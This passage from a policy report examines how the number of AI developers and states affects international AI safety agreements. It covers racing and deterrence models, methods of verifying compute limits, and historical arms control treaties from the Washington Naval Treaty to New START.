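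Whether both states accept this deal depends on the gap between them. In the same example, a laggard one unit behind refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At a gap of two units, both states accept. At three or more, the leader refuses because it expects to win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect" because the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

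They found the effect when discoveries were frequent, each was unlikely to be the breakthrough, and the benefits of ordinary AI were moderate. The stakes of winning also had to be high. When they reduced the penalty for losing from 4 per period to 1, the laggard accepted a deal at any gap but the leader always refused, because a race had become less threatening to it. If ordinary AI brings little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal, while a very large benefit leads to a race at any gap.

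Paying a rival to stop research can work less well than sharing technology with it, because the state that pays moves further ahead over time. Suppose the leader would stop paying once its lead reached five units. A laggard four units behind knows that the payments will soon end and that its chances will then be worse, so it starts racing first. The leader foresees this and stops paying even earlier, and the deal can unravel from the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager also found cases in which only payments worked.

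The bargain sometimes survives without perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but a failure would reveal it. For some parameter values, the laggard still prefers to comply because research is expensive and the breakthrough is far away. In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share one unit at fixed intervals. This can work for a while, but a leader whose research is unlucky may have nothing new to share, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

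An AI version of the bargain would need technology that helps the laggard without bringing it much closer to the breakthrough. Medical or industrial applications might qualify, but general methods for training better models probably would not. The laggard would also have to accept that its rival will make the breakthrough first. If Chinese leaders believed that making the breakthrough first would let the United States dominate China, help with ordinary AI might not persuade them.

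Stafford and Trager model only two states, although they think the basic problem is similar with more. Several laggards would make the bargain harder for a leader. If states divided the benefit of shared knowledge equally, sharing a unit of knowledge with one laggard would reduce its value to the leader from 0.9 to 0.45, and sharing it with four would reduce it to 0.18. Some laggards would also be further behind than others, so one might be too close to the leader to give up while another was too far behind for the leader to bother bargaining with. A single refusal could keep the race going.

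### Threats instead of promises

States could also try to restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that seems close to building AI that would let it dominate the others can expect its rivals to disable the project, which deters every state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states already have much of the ability and motive to disable each other's projects, and that clearer rules about what would provoke a response could make the situation more stable.

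Deterrence can work even if the threat is uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 3 if neither side races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. Suppose that a state racing alone has its project disabled with probability *q* and then ends up with 1. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than 3 when *q* is above one third. A rival with a 60% chance of noticing the project in time and a 60% chance of then stopping it would be just enough to deter the state, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, slightly more than one third.

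Several objections concern the first of those probabilities. AI improves gradually, so there may be no clear point at which a project becomes intolerable. A decisive advance could come from a better method that outsiders cannot see, or come too quickly for them to respond. Defenders of the scheme can reply that governments have intelligence services, that the largest projects need conspicuous data centres, and that a state unsure of the exact limit may stay well short of it.

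The second probability is doubtful too. A state can spread a project over several sites, protect it or keep copies of a model, and interference would then only delay the project. Defenders might answer that a delay is valuable if the states use it to negotiate. But a state that expects interference also has a reason to hide its work, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

The most serious objection to MAIM is that a state whose project has been disabled may strike back, and both sides may have nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main dangers of a race to AGI, especially if a state cannot convincingly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. But they also consider cooperation and carefully designed deterrence possible alternatives to racing. Whether MAIM reduces the danger of war therefore depends on the alternative. It looks reckless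 compared with a working agreement, but less so compared with an open race in which states might attack anyway.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires every state able to build dominant AI to have at least one rival able and willing to stop it, but the number of states does not have to be two. Companies do not have the option to stop a rival this way, so the number of companies matters mainly because governments have more projects to watch when there are more companies.

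With more states, however, each may leave the risk of acting to another. Suppose a rival loses a quarter as much by stopping a project as it would if the project succeeded. A single rival will always act. If several rivals cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, each will act only some of the time. In equilibrium, the chance that nobody acts is 6% with two rivals and 16% with four. This is Waltz's argument about unclear responsibility, and it applies whenever punishing a broken agreement also harms the state imposing the punishment.

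More states also create more opportunities for mistakes. If, as an illustration, each state has a 2% chance per year of wrongly attacking any one rival's project, the chance of at least one such attack is 4% with two states. With five states, each has four possible targets, so there are 20 possible mistaken attacks and the chance rises to 33%. States that share information could keep the risk lower. But deterrence by sabotage leaves little time to check a suspicion, so it probably works better between two states than among five.

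## Verification with few and with many developers

Competitors can count on each other's restraint only if they would find out about a breach in time. *Verification* is how parties check that others keep an agreement. A larger group gives inspectors more to check, but the number of developers often matters less than the number of places where someone could break the rules. Inspecting two companies with 50 data centres each takes more work than inspecting five companies with four each.

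### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement could cap the amount of compute or restrict how developers use it, for example by letting them run existing models but not train larger ones. It could also require safety practices, such as tests for dangerous abilities, or set conditions for *deployment*, the release of a model for use. Inspectors can check a cap on hardware just by counting chips. To check a rule on safety tests, they have to know which models a company has trained, whether it tested the same models it uses, and what the tests showed.

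Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that developers confidentially declare what compute they own and how they use it. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No hidden data centres exist.

Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They point out that a cheater will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres, the agreement's real detection rate is about 40%.

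Each new developer gives inspectors more declarations and more known data centres to check. The work of finding hidden data centres depends mainly on how much territory inspectors must search and how many chips are unaccounted for, so a tenth company in a country they already cover adds little to it. A new state matters more, because inspectors need its permission to enter. If it stays outside the agreement, it can host data centres for anyone.

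### Following the chips

Inspectors can keep track of many developers by watching the few companies that supply them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated this supply is. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Three firms make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

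The factory would record each chip's identity in a registry. Inspectors would follow the chip through testing, packaging and installation, and owners would report every later sale or move. Inspectors would then visit random samples of chips to confirm their registered locations. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, governments would normally refuse transfers to buyers outside the system and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

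The work at the factory is the same whether the chips go to two developers or 20. The number of chips that inspectors have to sample also depends mostly on how many chips there are in total. Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if an owner has diverted 500 chips. If one company owns a million chips, the inspectors have to check about 6,000. If 100 companies own 10,000 each, the inspectors have to check about 60 per company, which is also 6,000 in total. More owners still mean more travel and paperwork.

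Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 chips. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. This problem would shrink if a registry began soon, because at the current rate of growth, a registry of only new chips would cover about three quarters of the world's AI compute after 18 months.

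The same concentration creates a political difficulty because most of these suppliers are in the United States or countries friendly to it. A registry based on them would give the United States more control than China, which has its own reasons to build a separate supply chain. If it did, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect the supply chain to disperse in the next few years, and they think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today.

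### Finding data centres and going inside

Large data centres use so much electricity that their cooling equipment is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts (MW), which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings. This limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities. But if a state tries to hide a facility, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

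Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, and any number of parties can use the same images. The cost therefore hardly depends on the number of developers, but it rises quickly if an agreement covers smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

Inspectors can also enter data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. For a very large site, the labour would be a small part of the total cost. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run. If a permanent team of 50 inspectors cost $500,000 per person a year, it would add $25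 million a year, or 2.5% of the running costs. If the same gigawatt were spread over 100 sites with five inspectors each, inspection would cost $250 million a year, or about a quarter of the running costs.

Many small developers rent their compute from the same few cloud companies, so one inspection can cover several of them. But if inspectors find a breach, they have to work out whether the cloud company or its customer was responsible, and whether a government was behind it. Each additional country also has to let inspectors in and agree on how much notice they give and what they may see. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze such legal and political barriers, but they note that these may stop an agreement before the technical limits do.

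### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector in a data centre can see that chips are running but not what they are computing. One solution is for developers to keep records of each training run, including the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on chips they trust and compare the results with the records. Koopmanschap and Barten credit this idea to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying rules on AI training. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake records of work it never did, so inspectors would need further tests.

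If inspectors repeat 2% of all training, they need about 2% as much compute as the industry used for training, no matter how many developers there are. But each developer writes its own software, so inspectors have to learn a new system for each developer they inspect.

Repeating the declared work does not reveal whether the chips also did something else. Inspectors could look for undeclared work with power meters, because a cluster that uses more power than its declared work needs may be running something else. They could also use *network taps*, devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips.

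Inspectors can measure a developer's compute only imprecisely, which can make many developers easier to check than a few. Suppose the margin of error is 5% and a forbidden training run needs 10,000 chips. If two developers own 500,000 chips each, either could hide 25,000, more than enough for the run. If ten developers own 100,000 each, none could hide more than 5,000, so at least two would have to cheat together.

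The most precise method uses security features inside the chips. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can then produce a signed certificate showing what code and data went into a model, which is a form of *hardware-based attestation*. A related feature, *confidential computing*, lets an inspector run a test on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

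Once these features are in the chips, checking another developer costs little. But developers mostly buy the same chips, so a single flaw could undermine the checks on all of them. Such features have a mixed security record. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024. Some flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state may also distrust any chip that its rival designed or made.

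External devices avoid some of these problems, because inspectors can add them to existing chips and both sides can examine their design. But they are at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a network tap that both sides could trust, and leaves the search for hidden compute to other methods. Baker and colleagues think precise results may require one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

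Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that, until the technology is ready, inspectors can often compensate with more physical access. That would make an early agreement possible, but more intrusive.

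### People inside the companies

Building a frontier model takes many people, and any of them might report a breach. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of the 287 GPT-4 contributors knew of a breach and had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18%.

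Whistleblowers are more useful for checking a few large developers than many small ones, and they may become less useful as AI takes over more of the work. A formal programme could help by giving employees regular private contact with inspectors, a way to report anonymously and perhaps a reward. However, protection from an employer does little for someone whose own government ordered the breach, so the reliability of whistleblowing also depends on which countries take part.

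Inspectors could also interview employees separately and look for contradictions. Both methods need little new technology, so Baker and colleagues consider them unusually practical at short notice. But nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. More developers would mean more interviews, and each new country may require other languages and legal arrangements.

Independent evaluators working inside a company could check safety practices that are hard to detect from chips or power meters. For example, they could test unreleased models and find out whether managers acted on a bad result. Each developer would need its own team, so eight companies would need about four times as many evaluators as two. Evaluators who moved between companies could compare practices, but they might also carry secrets to a rival. Those who stay with one company for years may become reluctant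 to criticise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits and hardware tests with continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

States can also gather information through their intelligence services, which do not need the other side's cooperation. A country with weak services might trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States, because each has a strong interest in catching the other in a violation. Rivalry between two states can therefore provide information for everyone else, though each may exaggerate what it finds. Companies that make an agreement without governments have no equivalent to these intelligence services.

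### When more actors can cross the limit

These methods work best when only a few organisations have enough compute to break the rules. How many have enough depends on where the limit is set. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, a modern rack of AI servers can perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second and uses 120 kilowatts. If developers use 40% of the racks' computing capacity, reaching the limits in about two months would take the following equipment.

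| Limit on a training run | Racks needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ calculations | 1,000 | 120 MW |
| 10²⁵ calculations | 10 | 1.2 MW |
| 10²⁴ calculations | 1 | 0.12 MW |

Few organisations have 1,000 such racks, and satellites could find a site that uses 120 MW. Many universities and ordinary companies could afford a single rack. The strictest of these limits comes from a draft agreement by Scher and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The agreement would also require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s.

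Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount halved every year, an ability that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than 10,000 after about three and a half years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute limit falls, inspectors will still be able to track new chips and monitor known ones, at a higher cost, but will not find every hidden facility. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent dangerous uses indefinitely, but could give societies time to prepare defences.

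Open-weight models add many more actors to monitor, because modifying a published model takes far less compute than training a new frontier model. The MIRI draft would ban using more than 10²³ calculations to further train an existing model, but a single rack could perform that many in about six days. Inspectors could hardly watch everyone able to do that. Checking that frontier developers do not publish dangerous models is much easier, since anyone can see when a model is published. An agreement with many developers might therefore have to restrict publication instead of controlling how people use the models afterwards.

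### False alarms

Inspectors can also suspect a party that has kept its word. If each party has an independent 2% chance of causing a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 4% with two parties (1 − 0.98²) and 15% with eight (1 − 0.98⁸). Over ten years, these chances rise to about 33% and 80%.

These figures assume that each party has the same risk of a false alarm, whatever its size. If alarms come from individual sites, the number of parties may not matter. If each site has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each year, 160 sites have a 15% chance of at least one, whether two or eight developers own them.

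The damage from a false alarm depends on the response. Under a grim trigger, one mistake would end the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest a graded response that starts with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation and only then by measures such as temporarily shutting down some chips. Two parties may have nobody to settle a dispute between them, while a larger group can ask members with no stake in it to judge the evidence.

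Alarms need to be investigated because most may be false even when inspectors are competent. Suppose that in a given year each party has a 1% chance of cheating and about a 2% chance of setting off a false alarm, and that inspectors would catch 80% of cheats. Each party then has a 0.8% chance of setting off a true alarm, so only 29% of alarms are real. If a follow-up investigation confirms 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, 78% of confirmed alarms are real. Among eight parties, the yearly chance of at least one false alarm is 15%, but the chance that one is confirmed is only 1.6%. The drawback is that the share of cheats caught falls from 80% to 72%.

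Baker and colleagues recommend combining several independent methods, which involves a similar choice. Suppose inspectors use three methods, each of which catches half of all breaches and has a 2% chance of a false alarm per party each year. If they act whenever any method raises an alarm, they catch 88% of breaches, but with eight parties there is a 38% chance of at least one false alarm a year. If they wait until two methods agree, that chance falls to about 1%, but they catch only half of the breaches. A large group therefore has more reason to require a second piece of evidence, although waiting for it also lengthens the detection lag.

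### Mutual inspection or a shared inspectorate

Two states can inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. If every party insists on inspecting every other, *n* parties need *n*(*n* − 1) inspections, which is 2 for two parties and 56 for eight. A shared inspectorate needs only one inspection per party, which also reduces false alarms. If each inspection had an independent 2% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 68% with 56 inspections and 15% with the shared inspectorate's eight.

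An inspectorate also has fixed costs, such as headquarters, laboratories and training. Suppose these equal the cost of ten inspections. Two parties would then pay for 2 inspections under mutual inspection, but the equivalent of 12 with an inspectorate. The inspectorate becomes cheaper once there are five parties, who would pay for the equivalent of 15 inspections with it and 20 under mutual inspection.

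The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' records of nuclear material, inspects sites, installs surveillance equipment, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one as a possible guide for AI. Baker and colleagues think that parties may find it easier to trust a neutral body not to steal secrets or damage equipment. But such a body takes longer to set up and has no intelligence service, and the IAEA has often learned of breaches from national ones. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

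Two states could probably start verification sooner by inspecting each other, while eight would almost certainly need a common body with rules for deciding when a party has broken the agreement. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) left open who would make such decisions and how nations would divide power. Two years later, Koopmanschap and Barten list these among the questions for future work. An accused state may have allies who delay a finding if the agreement has many members, and can reject the accusation itself if there are only two.

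### The conflict between transparency and security

A state may refuse inspections even if it has no violations to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman do not consider the cost of inspections a serious obstacle, because it is usually negligible compared with the cost of arming.

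In their model, one state may build weapons in secret and another may monitor it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. A simple example with invented numbers and no discounting shows how these two requirements can conflict. Suppose the agreement is worth 3 to the state that might cheat, and 0 if it collapses. Cheating lowers that state's payoff by 0.2 per period, and a successful secret project is worth 9. If the project has a 10% chance of success per period, inspectors have to catch it at least 15% of the time to deter the state. If the chance is 20%, that minimum rises to 42%.

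Suppose that inspections good enough to catch more than 30% of cheating would also expose the state to attack. An agreement is then possible in the first case, with a detection rate between 15% and 30%, but not in the second. Faster secret progress therefore makes agreement harder. This is a concern for AI because a breakthrough might come quickly.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worse when the banned activity is small, quick, spread over many sites, similar to civilian work or close to other secrets. AI development meets several of these conditions. The same chips can train a dangerous model or serve ordinary customers, and a data centre may hold the model, the methods behind it and users' private data. If armed forces or intelligence agencies use the same buildings, a state has even more to protect. But frontier training still needs large sites, and private companies own most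 of them.

Coe and Vaynman's main model has two states, and they report similar results when both can arm, but they do not compare two rivals with several. The conflict between verification and secrecy is probably sharper when two hostile states inspect each other directly, since everything an inspector learns goes to the opponent best able to use it. Adding rivals does not necessarily help. If each rival's inspection team had an independent 3% chance of stealing an important secret, a party would face a 3% risk with one rival and 19% with seven. A shared inspectorate would need only one team, but a state may doubt that the team is neutral. Coe and Vaynman found that Iraq obstructed international weapons inspectors in the 1990s because it expected the United States to use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

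The United States and China could employ inspectors from countries that lack frontier AI and that both governments trust. Few countries would qualify if most of the world had sided with one rival or the other.

Technology might ease the conflict between verification and secrecy by letting inspectors learn only whether a developer complied. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where programs could check a developer's records without revealing them. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which the inspecting side supplies and secures the chips, while the inspected side controls what information leaves the building. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that such tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Every party's security experts would still have to trust the tools. An agreement among eight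 states would need approval from eight teams of experts instead of the two needed for a bilateral agreement, and the most suspicious team could hold it up.

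## Arms control among two, several and many states

States have agreed to limit weapons in groups of every size. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. The closest historical parallels to a safety agreement between AI powers are bargains between leading powers that could each have kept arming, and these are a small part of the total.

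### Two superpowers

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed even though only two powers mattered. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would manage all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls settled later.

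Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. Under Baruch's plan, inspectors would have entered the Soviet Union while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were building. The talks had stalled by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

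In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missile forces. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles, so a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent. The Americans also wanted to inspect Soviet missile and space-launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had largely caught up with the United States, and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two missile defence sites. An interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. The Americans had more bombers and more missiles with several warheads, so neither force was clearly superior and both governments could defend the deal at home.

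Under SALT, each side counted the other's silos by satellite instead of through inspections, and both promised not to interfere with these satellites or hide missiles from them. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for why arms control succeeded in 1972 after failing in 1964. However, the weapons had also become easier to identify. In 1962 American intelligence could find the main Soviet launch facilities but struggled to tell military rockets from civilian ones, because both used the same boosters and pads. By 1971 the military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Better satellites would have helped less if the two kinds of rocket had still looked alike.

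The parties to an agreement can also want different things from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival) and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in negotiating the ABM Treaty. But SALT limited launchers and not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads to the launchers they had.

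The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspections because the missiles it covered travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. Coe and Vaynman describe two rounds of talks. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such visits to their own factories either. In the second, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one production site. They also devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides considered that risk acceptable.

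Two leaders who want a deal can still fail to reach one. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that they should cut their nuclear arsenals drastically, but they could not agree on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences that Gorbachev wanted to confine to the laboratory for ten years. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, blames the failure on mistrust, uncertainty about the new technology and the two men's different aims. Reagan offered to share the defences once they worked, but Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. The exchange suggests that a promise to share AI technology may also be hard to make believable.

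Talks on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took nine years, from 1982 to 1991, although only two states took part. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after the signing, leaving strategic weapons in four countries. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had to join the treaty and promise to give up their weapons before it could take effect in 1994.

Its successor, New START, took only about a year to negotiate, partly because the two sides could build on START. It took effect in 2011 and required each side to cut its deployed strategic warheads to 1,550 by February 2018. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended it for five years without conditions. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on talks about weapons outside the treaty. Inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic, never resumed. Russia suspended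 its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

### Three to five powers

The fastest of the major agreements had five parties. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington in November 1921 and signed a naval treaty less than three months later. It limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67, in that order, and stopped most construction of these ships for ten years. All five wanted to save money after the First World War. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60% in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American code-breakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew how low a ratio Japan would accept.

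The treaty had no inspections. Battleships take years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought spies and newspapers would reveal any that mattered. Coe and Vaynman contrast this with the same powers' failure to limit armies and air forces. Factories for civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. France would not accept limits without inspections. Britain opposed them, partly because inspections would have shown France how little Britain could do to defend it.

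Competition soon moved to cruisers. The Washington treaty capped each one at 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, and the navies began building many close to that size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set one for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept its cruiser limits. Japanese naval officers increasingly resented their country's lower ratio. Japan demanded equality, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and was free of both treaties' limits at the end of 1936, after about 14 years of unequal terms.

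Three nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. They had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. Instruments could not reliably tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In July 1963 the negotiators set underground tests aside and agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect without entering another's territory.

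More than 100 states joined the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but France and China refused and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The original parties could tolerate this because neither country was close to catching up with the superpowers. Leading AI developers would find it harder to tolerate a hold-out only a few months behind them.

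China has also stayed outside the limits on American and Russian strategic weapons. When the United States pressed it to join talks in 2019 and 2020, China had a few hundred warheads while the other two had several thousand each. Chinese officials replied that the larger powers should first reduce their arsenals to China's level. By 2025 China had about 600 warheads, still far fewer than either. Equal limits would let China expand its arsenal, and limits based on existing numbers would make it permanently inferior, as the 1964 freeze would have done to the Soviet Union.

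A third power can also make equality unacceptable. Two states that each want at least as many warheads as the other can both be satisfied with equal numbers. But if each of three states, A, B and C, wants at least as many as the other two combined, then A must have at least B + C, B at least A + C, and C at least A + B. Together, these conditions require the total to be at least twice itself, which is possible only if no state has any warheads. All three can be satisfied if each wants only to match its strongest rival, or to keep enough weapons to retaliate. But American officials who fear that Russia and China might act together may not accept either standard.

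### Agreements with many members

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) had 22 members but only two sides, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and gave each side the same ceiling for tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Earlier talks between the two alliances, from 1973 to 1989, had produced no agreement. Nelson attributes this to a lack of interest among senior leaders and to proposals that did little about the danger of a surprise attack. The CFE negotiations took 20 months. Soon afterwards the Warsaw Pact dissolved, and several former members later joined NATO, so ceilings for two alliances no longer made sense. A revised treaty never took effect, and Russia left the original in 2023.

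The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 achieved nearly universal membership by setting unequal terms. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members agreed not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear work. They kept the right to use nuclear energy, although plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb.

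Such inspections were intrusive but revealed little about other military forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspections for industrial espionage. They also saw an advantage, because inspections could show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 2026 there are nine, partly because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and partly because alliances and the cost of a bomb discouraged other countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty survived North Korea's departure, whereas a treaty between two states would end if either one left.

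The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. A leak of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Detection therefore took well over a decade. Because the violator was one of the two superpowers, a treaty between them alone would have had the same weakness.

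The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has about as many members, but it includes inspections of military and industrial sites. Negotiators needed more than a decade, and chemical companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But international investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013.

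| Agreement | Parties | Equality | How parties checked | Length of talks | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | Fixed unequal ratios | Spies, newspapers | 3 months | 1923–1936 | Fewer battleships, more cruisers |
| Baruch Plan | 2 principal powers | American monopoly | Proposed international inspectors | 6 months | Never | Failed |
| Partial Test Ban | 3, then over 100 | Same rule for all | Each country's own instruments | 5 years | Since 1963 | Core stopped atmospheric tests, two powers stayed out |
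| NPT | About 190 | Two tiers | International inspectors | 3 years | Since 1970 | Slow spread of nuclear weapons |
| ABM Treaty (SALT) | 2 | Rough parity | Satellites | 2.5 years | 1972–2002 | Ended when the United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Over 180 | Same rule for all | No inspections | 3 years | Since 1975 | Large Soviet breach |
| INF | 2 | Zero for both | Inspectors, satellites | 7 years, with a break | 1988–2019 | Removed a class of missiles, ended after American charges of Russian cheating |
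| CFE | 22 in two alliances | Equal alliances | Inspectors, satellites | 20 months | 1992–2023 | Large cuts, then out of date |
| START | 2, later 5 | Equal limits | Inspectors, satellites | 9 years | 1994–2009 | Large cuts |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Over 190 | Same rule for all | International inspectors | 12 years | Since 1997 | Declared stockpiles gone, some later use |
| New START | 2 | Equal limits | Inspectors until 2020, satellites | 1 year | 2011–2026 | Expired without a successor |

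The table does not show that two parties agree faster than larger groups. Talks lasted about five years on average for the four successful bilateral treaties and about four years for the six treaties with more parties. If we count the CFE talks from 1973, the second average rises to nearly seven years, so which group took longer depends on the start date chosen for those talks.

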